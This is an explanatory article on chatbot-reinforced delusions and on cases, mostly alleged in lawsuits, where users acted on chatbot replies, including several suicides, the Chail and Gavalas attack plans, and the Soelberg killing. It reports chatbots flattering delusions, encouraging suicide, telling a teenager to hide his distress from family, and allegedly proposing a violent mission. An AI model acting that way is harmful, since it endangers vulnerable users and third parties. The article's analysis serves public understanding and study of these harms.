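# Chatbot-reinforced delusions and users who acted on what a chatbot told them

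## What is a chatbot-reinforced delusion?

A chatbot-reinforced delusion is a false belief that forms or grows stronger while a person talks with a chatbot that keeps agreeing with it. Allan Brooks, an Ontario man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis, asked ChatGPT for help with his son's assignment and over three weeks became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) reports that he grew anxious and paranoid and lost sleep and appetite.

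In the wider pattern, a user tells a chatbot something false, or says they intend to hurt themselves or someone else, the chatbot affirms it, and the user acts on it. A person who wants to die may not be deluded, so the suicides and the delusions overlap only partly. They belong together because the chatbot fails in much the same way in both, by going along with the user when a friend or a doctor would have pushed back.

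### Delusions and their themes

Psychiatrists use the word "delusion" more narrowly than most people do. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Under the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, the belief must also be outside what is normal in the person's culture (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One*). So someone who believes a chatbot's praise of a formula, but drops the idea once a mathematician points out the error, was mistaken but not deluded.

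Press accounts rarely let a reader make that distinction, because most don't include a clinician's description of an examination. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) suspect that the reported cases include several different conditions. Some people may have a psychotic illness for which AI merely supplied the subject matter. Others may hold what psychiatrists call an overvalued idea, a strong preoccupation that falls short of psychosis.

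The beliefs vary less in content than in severity. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues gathered 20 cases from the media and found three recurring themes. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists them as spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment. Spiritual awakening includes discoveries and missions. One user felt called to save the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" written with a chatbot. Users who believe that the AI is conscious or divine often believe that they have a special role too. One received the title "spark bearer" for bringing a persona called Lumina to life. In the romantic cases, the user is sure that the chatbot loves them back.

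Tong and colleagues, drawing their examples from the King's College collection, add persecution as a fourth theme. In one case, a chatbot told a user that the FBI was targeting them. Their list and Morrin's overlap heavily, but both rest on the same press stories, so neither independently confirms the other. Journalists also pick striking cases, and less dramatic delusions could be common but go unreported.

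People have had delusions about radio, television and satellites for as long as those things have existed, but a television set did not answer them. Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, a shift from delusions about a technology to delusions that a person builds with it. When the belief is that the AI is alive or in love, the chatbot is both the subject of the delusion and what keeps confirming it. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, identify this dual role as a distinctive feature of the cases.

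### Where the idea came from, and the quarrel over its name

In August 2023, before the cases emerged, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that the idea began as a "gut feeling" after some experiments with ChatGPT. In the editorial, Østergaard argued that a chat feels like talking to a person even though the user knows the chatbot is a machine, and that this mismatch might feed delusions in someone already disposed to them. Few users understand how chatbots work, which also leaves room for suspicion.

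Østergaard had no real patients to describe, so the editorial used invented examples. In one, a person stays up all night with a chatbot, comes up with a plan to save the planet from carbon emissions, and emails it to Al Gore. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) notes that the editorial sounded speculative when it appeared. Since then, chatbot users, and especially their relatives, have written to Østergaard with their own accounts. Østergaard is now "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal role, but calls this opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone has tested it.

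By 2025 the press had settled on the name "AI psychosis". No diagnostic manual recognises such a condition, and many researchers dislike the phrase.

Part of the trouble is that "psychosis" refers to a group of symptoms: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised thinking and a loss of drive and feeling. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin said the cases showed clear delusions but none of the other symptoms that would suggest a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia. Tong and colleagues see more of a resemblance to schizophrenia, because some users withdraw from other people and their behaviour changes dramatically. Au Yeung and colleagues think these withdrawn users still want company but seek all of it from the chatbot. Some also gladly let it make their decisions and settle their moral questions, whereas a patient with schizophrenia may feel an outside force controlling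 their thoughts against their will. Au Yeung's reading fits the published descriptions better, though these are mostly second-hand.

The name also suggests that the AI caused the illness. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to it for that reason in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026). He prefers "AI-associated psychosis", since heavy chatbot use might itself be an early symptom. Nicholls and colleagues write "AI-associated delusions", which also avoids the doubtful word "psychosis". Their term means delusions that arose or grew during chatbot use, whatever the cause.

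Some publications still use the disputed names. Tong and colleagues chose "AI-induced psychosis" and explained that they do not mean "induced" causally, but few people who encounter the phrase on its own will see that explanation. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (October 2026) used both names. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) keeps "AI psychosis", but only as a descriptive label.

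Au Yeung and colleagues point out that naming chatbot-reinforced delusions as a diagnosis might prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and would give researchers a common way to count cases, much as "gaming disorder" drew attention to problem gaming. But existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder may already fit, and a category based on anecdotes could become fixed too early. It might also group different kinds of case together. The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors distinguish cases in which the AI sets off new symptoms, worsens old ones, helps to write a harmful story, or is the subject of the delusion. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous says that what clinics see "seems very different" from what the press describes.

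### How a chatbot comes to agree

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that calculates which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. It adds a token and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the reply is true, and the model can produce a fluent, confident-sounding falsehood as easily as a fact. Engineers call these falsehoods "hallucinations", a confusing term here because they are unrelated to psychiatric symptoms such as hearing voices.

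A model's context window is the text it can use to produce its next reply, including the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. In the original ChatGPT, the window was 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so after a handful of exchanges the model could no longer use the start of the conversation. Nicholls and colleagues note that some later models can take in more than a million tokens, which is enough for a very long conversation.

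If a user writes that the neighbours are watching the house and the chatbot agrees, both messages become part of the text that the model continues on the next turn. Because both messages treat the surveillance as real, a likely continuation will too. The model picks up patterns from this text (researchers call this in-context learning), including the user's tone and way of interpreting events. This is a large part of what makes chatbots useful, for example to a writer who wants the fourth chapter to match the first three. But the model can't observe the neighbours and has only the conversation to go on. A delusional spiral occurs when the user and chatbot keep building on each other's false claims.

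The usual explanation for why the chatbot agreed is a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Prediction alone does not explain it, since people contradict each other in plenty of human writing. In this later stage, people rate the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate, according to research that Au Yeung and colleagues cite. Training on such ratings therefore teaches the model to agree.

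Researchers call the outcome sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a test called SycEval, in which several models answered mathematical and medical questions. The rate of "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer to fit the user's wrong one, was 14.66 per cent. This figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot will give in to a user who asks something like whether a dream was a message, because the test questions had correct answers that could be looked up.

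Nicholls and colleagues use a distinction between two kinds of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the chatbot openly praises and affirms the user, for example by calling them a genius. In perspective sycophancy, it quietly adopts the user's view of the world, for example by soberly analysing a restaurant receipt for hidden messages without complimenting the user. Training a chatbot to stop giving compliments would not necessarily stop perspective sycophancy. Which kind matters more for delusions is an open question.

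### Conversations, memory and kinds of chatbot

A conversation, or session, is one continuous thread of messages, and a single user may have hundreds. Unless the chatbot has a feature that carries information between conversations, each new one starts without any record of the others. A user who returns with a belief from the night before then has at least a chance of getting a response that the earlier conversation hasn't influenced.

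Cross-conversation memory stores details from earlier threads and supplies them to the model in later ones, so a chatbot can return to old themes and keep up the same stance for weeks or months. Memory and a long context window can look alike to the user, because the chatbot seems to remember in both cases, but they work separately. A user can carry a belief through one very long thread without memory, or through many short threads with it. Researchers studying the effects of prolonged use have to specify which of the two they mean.

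Chatbots also differ in purpose. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, Chai or Character.AI, is meant to play a friend, a partner or a character. An assistant chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose tool for writing, looking things up or solving problems. This difference can disappear as a conversation goes on. Augustin and colleagues describe the assistant's polite helpfulness as a role that a user can coax the model out of, knowingly or not, by the way they write to it. Two men became attached to personas in assistant chatbots rather than companion products. One, who had severe mental illness, believed he had found a sentient being called Juliet inside ChatGPT, and the other believed a Gemini persona named Xia was his romantic partner.

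### Three meanings of "urging"

Plaintiffs and headline writers often say that a chatbot "urged" someone to do something. The word can mean any of three things, which require different evidence.

A chatbot proposes an act when it is the first to mention the idea. It encourages an act when the user brought up the idea and the chatbot approves of it or treats it as admirable. Giving practical help with a user's plan is close to encouragement, because it treats the plan as settled. A chatbot fails to discourage an act when the user has mentioned it and the chatbot neither approves nor objects, for example by offering sympathy or answering only the literal question.

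The same chatbot message can be a proposal or encouragement, depending on what the user said before it. Augustin and colleagues report allegations that chatbots advised users to stop taking medication and to see less of their families. Advice to stop medication was a proposal if the user had not mentioned stopping, but encouragement if the user had already announced the decision. In the second case, it also matters how firm the decision was beforehand. A quotation in a news story is seldom enough to tell which happened, so the reader needs the preceding turns of the conversation.

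Failing to discourage is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on what the chatbot ought to have written, and sometimes no single reply is at fault. Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and tells ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each time, it answers that the ache sounds normal and lists the symptoms she should see a doctor about. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but 20 a day could make her anxiety worse, and no person is there to notice the repetition.

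A chatbot can also contribute to an act without urging it in any of these senses. One allegation that Augustin and colleagues list is that chatbots confirmed users' suspicions of being monitored. Such a reply mentions no act, but a user who is now certain of being watched may confront a neighbour or flee the house because of it.

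## What happened in the cases that ended in suicide?

Five deaths between early 2023 and late 2025 show how differently chatbots can figure in a suicide. A Belgian man and an Alabama woman seem to have died because of a false belief that a chatbot had encouraged. Two teenagers and a man of 40 confided in a chatbot while they were in distress, and their families say that it made things worse. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from excerpts that a relative, a lawyer or a company chose. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

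### Deaths in which a delusion was central

The press reported the Belgian case in March 2023. A man in his thirties, extremely anxious about climate change, had spent six weeks writing to a character called Eliza on Chai, a companion chatbot app. Eliza ran on Chai's adaptation of GPT-J, a freely available language model. He came to believe that if he sacrificed his life, AI would save the planet.

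By his widow's account, he offered this bargain himself. Eliza went along with it and wrote that they would live together in paradise. It also asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. The chatbot plainly encouraged his suicide, though if his widow is right about the order of events, it did not propose it.

The widow gave the chat logs to journalists, which makes this account stronger than one based on memory alone. But the press printed only a few lines, too few to show whether Eliza ever objected or how the idea of a sacrifice developed over the six weeks. The widow said that without Eliza, her husband would still be alive. She knew his state of mind better than any reporter did, but she could not know whether he would have lived. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was adding a helpful message beneath conversations on unsafe topics. No lawsuit is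 known to have followed.

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for help with emails and expenses. She died in June 2025. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Madison's family sued OpenAI in California a year later, and the case drew press attention only in July 2026. The suit blames GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery that was behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. It alleges that the chatbot fed grandiose religious delusions until Madison believed she was a prophet.

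In one message, according to her family, ChatGPT told her that she was "not delusional" but "prophetic". People are seldom told this unless someone has suggested that they might be delusional, so ChatGPT may have been responding to her own doubt or a relative's. If so, it talked her out of a doubt that could have protected her. Another line quoted from the case calls the act surrender, not suicide. Without the preceding messages, nobody can tell whether that line proposed the act or encouraged an idea she already had. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

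In both cases, the person believed their death would serve a purpose. Someone who sees dying as a sacrifice or a calling may not consider themselves suicidal, and probably won't think a crisis line number is meant for them. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025, describes a similar delusion about Google's Gemini, though his case also involved a planned attack.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

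Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI for about ten months and became intensely attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024.

Romantic attachment is a common theme in AI-associated delusions, but Setzer's case does not fit the definition of a delusion well. The New York Times, which broke the story, reported that he knew the character was not a real person. A boy can love a character and withdraw from everyone else because of it without holding false beliefs about what it is.

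In the messages that the newspaper published, when Setzer brought up suicide, the chatbot stayed in character, told him not to talk that way and said it would not let him hurt himself. The lawsuit alleges a worse exchange, in which the chatbot asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubts about it, answered that this was no reason not to go through with it. In their final conversation, the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". That line doesn't mention death and would be ordinary in romantic role-play, but Setzer had earlier written about dying as a way for the two of them to be together, and he may well have taken it to mean that.

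His mother, Megan Garcia, told the newspaper that he had mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but no serious mental health problems before he began using the product. After he got into trouble at school, his parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. By then he was already a heavy user. Garcia thinks the chatbot caused his decline, but a boy who was becoming unwell for other reasons might also have used it more and more.

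Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety features. In court it argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected that argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). But she wrote only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, so the company could have raised the argument again later.

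In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, but did not publish the terms. A jury will therefore not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his is the best documented of the five deaths. He started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork, according to Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025). ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* reports that he also talked with it about current events, music and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. He used the GPT-4o model, and within about three months he was telling it that he thought about suicide.

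By then he had also lost his place on the school basketball team and had moved from the classroom to an online programme because of a worsening bowel illness. His family remembers him as a prankster who became withdrawn.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, and that from January 2025 it also answered his questions about methods. In March and April, when he described harming himself, it sometimes told him to get medical help. It also discouraged him from confiding in his mother. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT became a confidant* reports that the chatbot suggested his brother loved him but had met only a version of him. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT helped him draft a final note.

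The allegation that stands out most is that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. It allegedly offered their conversation as the place where someone would really see him. The reply didn't approve of suicide, but it may have done more harm than approval would have, because Adam was close to asking for rescue and it told him to hide the sign from the people who could have intervened.

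The complaint also cites counts from OpenAI's own monitoring, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. The ratio is weak evidence against ChatGPT because ChatGPT tends to write far more words than its users, and every referral to the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline may add to its total.

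The 377 messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm are more informative. It scored 181 of them above 50 per cent confidence and 23 above 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The rise suggests that the company had the means to notice Adam getting worse, though it can't show whether the chatbot was the cause. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. In Raine's Senate testimony (2025), Adam's father complained that OpenAI calls neither the authorities nor the parents when its systems flag a user this way.

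In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of the company's main points, that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also said that he had looked for information on another AI platform and a website about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. It said he had misused ChatGPT under its terms of service by getting past warnings with innocent reasons for his questions. The New York Times had reported that ChatGPT itself supplied one of those reasons.

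The Washington Post later analysed Adam's account data, which the family's lawyers had provided, and found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. This need not conflict with OpenAI's figure, which counted directions to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", a wider category than warnings. By both counts, ChatGPT repeatedly pointed Adam towards help, so it did not only encourage him. But the counts don't show what else those replies contained. A chatbot can give a crisis number and then continue the same conversation, in that message or the next.

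OpenAI's point about Adam's history is serious. If he described it accurately, ChatGPT did not start his suicidal thoughts, but it could still have made them worse or made him less likely to tell anyone. A long history of such thoughts also calls for more caution from whoever he was talking to.

Both sides are quoting from the same conversations. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that OpenAI said it had filed the full transcripts under seal, so the judge can read them but the public can't. In *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine, the parents, make their allegations about anything outside their own experience "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has yet to prove. These include the claim, added in October 2025, that before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI had removed a safeguard that would have ended conversations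 about suicide.

### Where Raine v. OpenAI stands

The Raines' case has not yet gone to trial. Other plaintiffs, supported by OpenAI, asked for a single court to handle all the similar California suits. The Raines opposed the request and lost, as did First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son Stein-Erik Soelberg. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order dated 3 February, joined twelve suits and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. Four of the others concern the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. Another belongs to Allan Brooks, the Ontario man who believed he had invented a mathematical formula.

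The group had about two dozen lawsuits in July 2026, when plaintiffs' lawyers said at a hearing that it could reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reported that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December.

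The lawsuits depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it does even if the maker was careful. A service provider is usually liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families say that its design favoured emotional intimacy over safety, and that this is a product defect. They have also pleaded negligence, so if a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, their cases would be harder to win but could continue.

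One of the newest suits tests OpenAI's defence because the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, says that he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, states that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophy without being asked and that, when he began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, it romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers.

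If all of that is right, the company can't point to an earlier illness. But it's far from proven. According to the complaint itself, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor, so he had at least brought up philosophy. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That shows a preoccupation, but not whether it began with Mathias or the chatbot. Teenagers also often hide distress from parents and doctors, so the lack of a recorded history of illness is weaker evidence than a recorded history would be.

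### Austin Gordon and ChatGPT

Austin Gordon used ChatGPT for much longer than Adam Raine did, and for most of that time his use didn't look alarming. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, traces Gordon's relationship with the chatbot through court papers and interviews with his former partner, Megan Jones. Gordon started in early 2023 with silly stories, private jokes and questions such as how much a rhinoceros weighs.

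On Valentine's Day 2024, Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would answer. It replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, it answered the same declaration with "I love you too." OpenAI had released GPT-4o in between, in May 2024, and the change fits the complaint that this model was too eager to please. But by then ChatGPT also had much more of Gordon's conversation to imitate. By late 2024, he was calling the chatbot Juniper and it was calling him Seeker, and it had several times called itself his "digital father". It's impossible to tell from these two replies how much of the change came from the new model and how much from the conversation history.

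After he broke up with Jones for the last time, in 2025, Gordon told ChatGPT that he was still in love with her and wanted her back. It agreed with him that this was a bad idea for the moment. It also promised he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do" and invited him to keep coming back. A friend might say much the same after a breakup, but would also get tired, suggest going outside, or phone someone.

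Gordon died at 40. Cole places his death in October 2025, and police found his body on 2 November. Jones said he had sometimes struggled to feel understood and was surprised when people remembered small things about him. ChatGPT remembered such things easily. Nobody in Cole's account describes him believing he was a prophet or had a mission, so his death belongs with those in which the chatbot became a confidant, though the exchange of "I love you" resembles the romantic cases.

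His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. Her complaint blames ChatGPT's excessive sycophancy, human-like features and memory across conversations. Most seriously, it alleges that ChatGPT turned a picture book he had loved as a child into a lullaby about dying. If so, ChatGPT would have at least encouraged him to see death as a comfort, and it would have proposed the idea if he had not already talked about death that way. OpenAI called the case tragic and said it was reviewing the filings.

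The complaint runs to 59 pages and quotes conversations from several years, so the public has more of Gordon's own words than of Madison's or the Belgian man's, though his family selected them. Jones adds details that a transcript could not show, such as his habit of leaving his phone face down when he was with friends, but she is remembering him after his death and after reading what he wrote. The February 2026 order put Gray's suit into the same proceeding as the Raines', where the same ruling on products and services is pending for both.

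The table sets out the five deaths in order. "Not established" means that the public evidence does not settle who first raised the act.

| Person | Product and model | Length of use | Who first raised the act | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgian man, reported 2023 | Chai, adapted GPT-J | Six weeks | The user, by his widow's account | Excerpts from logs that she gave to the press |
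| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | Character.AI, the company's own model | About ten months | The user, in the published messages | Excerpts in a complaint and in the press |
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | About seven months | The user | Excerpts in court papers, a newspaper's analysis of his account data, full transcripts under seal |
| Christian Faith Madison, June 2025 | ChatGPT, GPT-4o | About six months | Not established | Excerpts in a complaint |
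| Austin Gordon, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT, earlier models and then GPT-4o | More than two and a half years | Not established | Long excerpts in a complaint, a former partner's memory |

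## What happened in the cases of violence and of drastic life decisions?

In every suicide where the evidence shows who first raised the idea of dying, it was the user. The cases of violence and drastic decisions are more mixed. Chatbots told one man to alert the authorities to a danger that didn't exist, told another to stop taking his medication, and invited a third to an apartment where nobody was waiting. A lawsuit alleges that a fourth man set out to cause mass deaths because Google's Gemini sent him. In the three remaining cases, all violent, either the user had the idea first or no published message is known to mention the act.

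### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. For the previous three weeks he had been writing to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. He pleaded guilty. His case is the only one of the seven known to have reached a judgment.

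Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so his Replika chatbot, Sarai, can't have proposed the attack. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge accepted that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021 and had applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family. Chail said he mainly wanted to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre.

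Sarai did encourage Chail, though. Three days after joining, he told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. It replied, "Absolutely I do" (Singleton, Gerken and McMahon, 2023, *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*). On 22 December he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it told him that this would be all right.

Sarai sometimes discouraged Chail from dying, but in the exchanges that the judge described, it never objected to the planned killing. When Chail said on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but then agreed that they would be united in death.

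One of those objections may have helped end the attack. Two months after his arrest, Chail told police that he had given himself up because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. The judge accepted this explanation, though Chail's own word is the only evidence for it.

Three psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail was. Two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic. The third, Professor Blackwood, who gave evidence for the prosecution, thought he was a lonely, frustrated young man who still knew he was talking to software. Chail had once asked the chatbot, Sarai, whether it loved him only because of its programming. It told him it was a robot, and a day later said their love was real.

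The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and possibly from September, and that he had the delusion that he was reaching an angel through the app. But Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, so the judge held him significantly responsible. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in hospital.

The psychiatrists disagreed less about the chatbot's role. Dr Brown of Broadmoor thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and Blackwood thought the chatbot may have strengthened his intentions. The judge made no finding on how much the chatbot mattered. Replika had not answered the BBC's request for comment when Singleton and colleagues published their report.

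### Alex Taylor and Stein-Erik Soelberg

Alex Taylor, who believed he had found a being called Juliet inside ChatGPT, was 35 when Florida police shot him dead on 25 April 2025. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Taylor had Asperger's syndrome, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Al-Sibai lists schizophrenia instead of schizoaffective disorder, and reports that Taylor had used ChatGPT in the past without trouble. His father told WPTV that Taylor was using AI to write a novel about corporations that had used AI to take over the world.

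In April, Taylor came to believe that Juliet was conscious, and then that OpenAI had murdered her. On the day he died, he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT encouraged his anger, writing "You should want blood" in one of the messages that Al-Sibai quotes. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues quote another message, in which ChatGPT told him to "ruin their signal" and ended with "Take me back." Given what he believed, Taylor may have read this as Juliet asking for revenge, even though it could pass for dialogue from his novel and nobody could follow it as an instruction.

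ChatGPT's safety filters eventually took effect, and it urged Taylor to get help. The same day, after an altercation, his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife. He never took the revenge on OpenAI that ChatGPT had applauded, but the confrontation with police was also part of his plan, and he had announced it himself.

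OpenAI told Rolling Stone, which had examined the transcripts, that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people. It said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might amplify "existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user. That is partly fair given Taylor's diagnoses, but he did not hold the belief about Juliet before he used the chatbot.

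In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had delusions about her, and Hawkinson (2025) reports that he had a history of mental health struggles. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months and posted some of the conversations on Instagram and YouTube, where journalists found them.

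Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft in December 2025. *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (Gülen, 2025) describes an exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly suggested that a blinking printer was tracking Soelberg and that his mother was probably conspiring to protect it. The estate claims that the chatbot helped direct his "paranoid delusions" at her (Fortune, 2025). No published message is known to have suggested harming her. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT gave Soelberg a reason to fear his mother, and he decided how to respond.

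*OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (Axios, 2025) reports that the complaint describes this as the first suit against an AI company over harm to a third party. That weakens one of OpenAI's usual defences, that the user broke ChatGPT's terms of service. OpenAI made this argument to the Raines about their son, but it can't make it about Adams, who was not the user. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

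### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father sued Google in federal court in California in March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, the complaint blames Gemini for Gavalas's decline in the seven weeks before his death. Of all the cases, this one includes the most serious allegation that a chatbot proposed an act.

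The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. He knew the chatbot as Xia, his wife. O'Brien (2026) reports that Gemini then allegedly guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and leave no witnesses. Gavalas went there and waited for a truck that Gemini had told him to expect. He gave up when none came, and the complaint alleges that nothing else stopped him, Money 105.5's *Lawsuit* reports.

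The truck's failure to arrive was good evidence that there was no secret war. But according to the suit, Gemini then told him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, and sent him on more missions to recover his captive wife. When those failed too, it allegedly encouraged him to die so that he could join it. AI Law Wiki dates the missions to between 29 September and 1 October, so he died only a few days after the first one.

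Google said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. It also said that its models are not perfect. The suit alleges that Google's system put 38 "sensitive query" markers on his account but that no person reviewed the conversations. Google disputes this, according to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot*.

The public knows about these conversations only from a complaint written by lawyers for Gavalas's father. Sentient wives and humanoid robots are common in science fiction, and Gavalas may have started a story that Gemini continued. Even so, if Gemini chose the airport and set the task, it proposed the attack, because stories don't usually require their readers to travel to a real place. If Gavalas supplied the place or asked for a mission, it would be more accurate to say that Gemini encouraged the attack.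 The complaint also accuses Google of designing Gemini to keep up "narrative immersion at all costs". The messages alone can't prove this, because a model trained to continue whatever text it is given could do the same without anyone having designed it to.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, an Ontario man who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history, so accounts of his case do not have to rely on excerpts chosen by a lawyer. The newspaper's analysis, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, covers more than 5,000 exchanges over 21 days in May 2025. Reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, had experts read others, and used AI systems to search and summarise the whole history. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later obtained the transcript and published a separate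 analysis. The transcript is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

Brooks, 47, worked as a recruiter near Toronto. For a couple of years he had used chatbots to find recipes, to get advice during his divorce, and once to ask whether a shepherd's pie would kill his dog. The answers had generally seemed right, and he had come to trust them.

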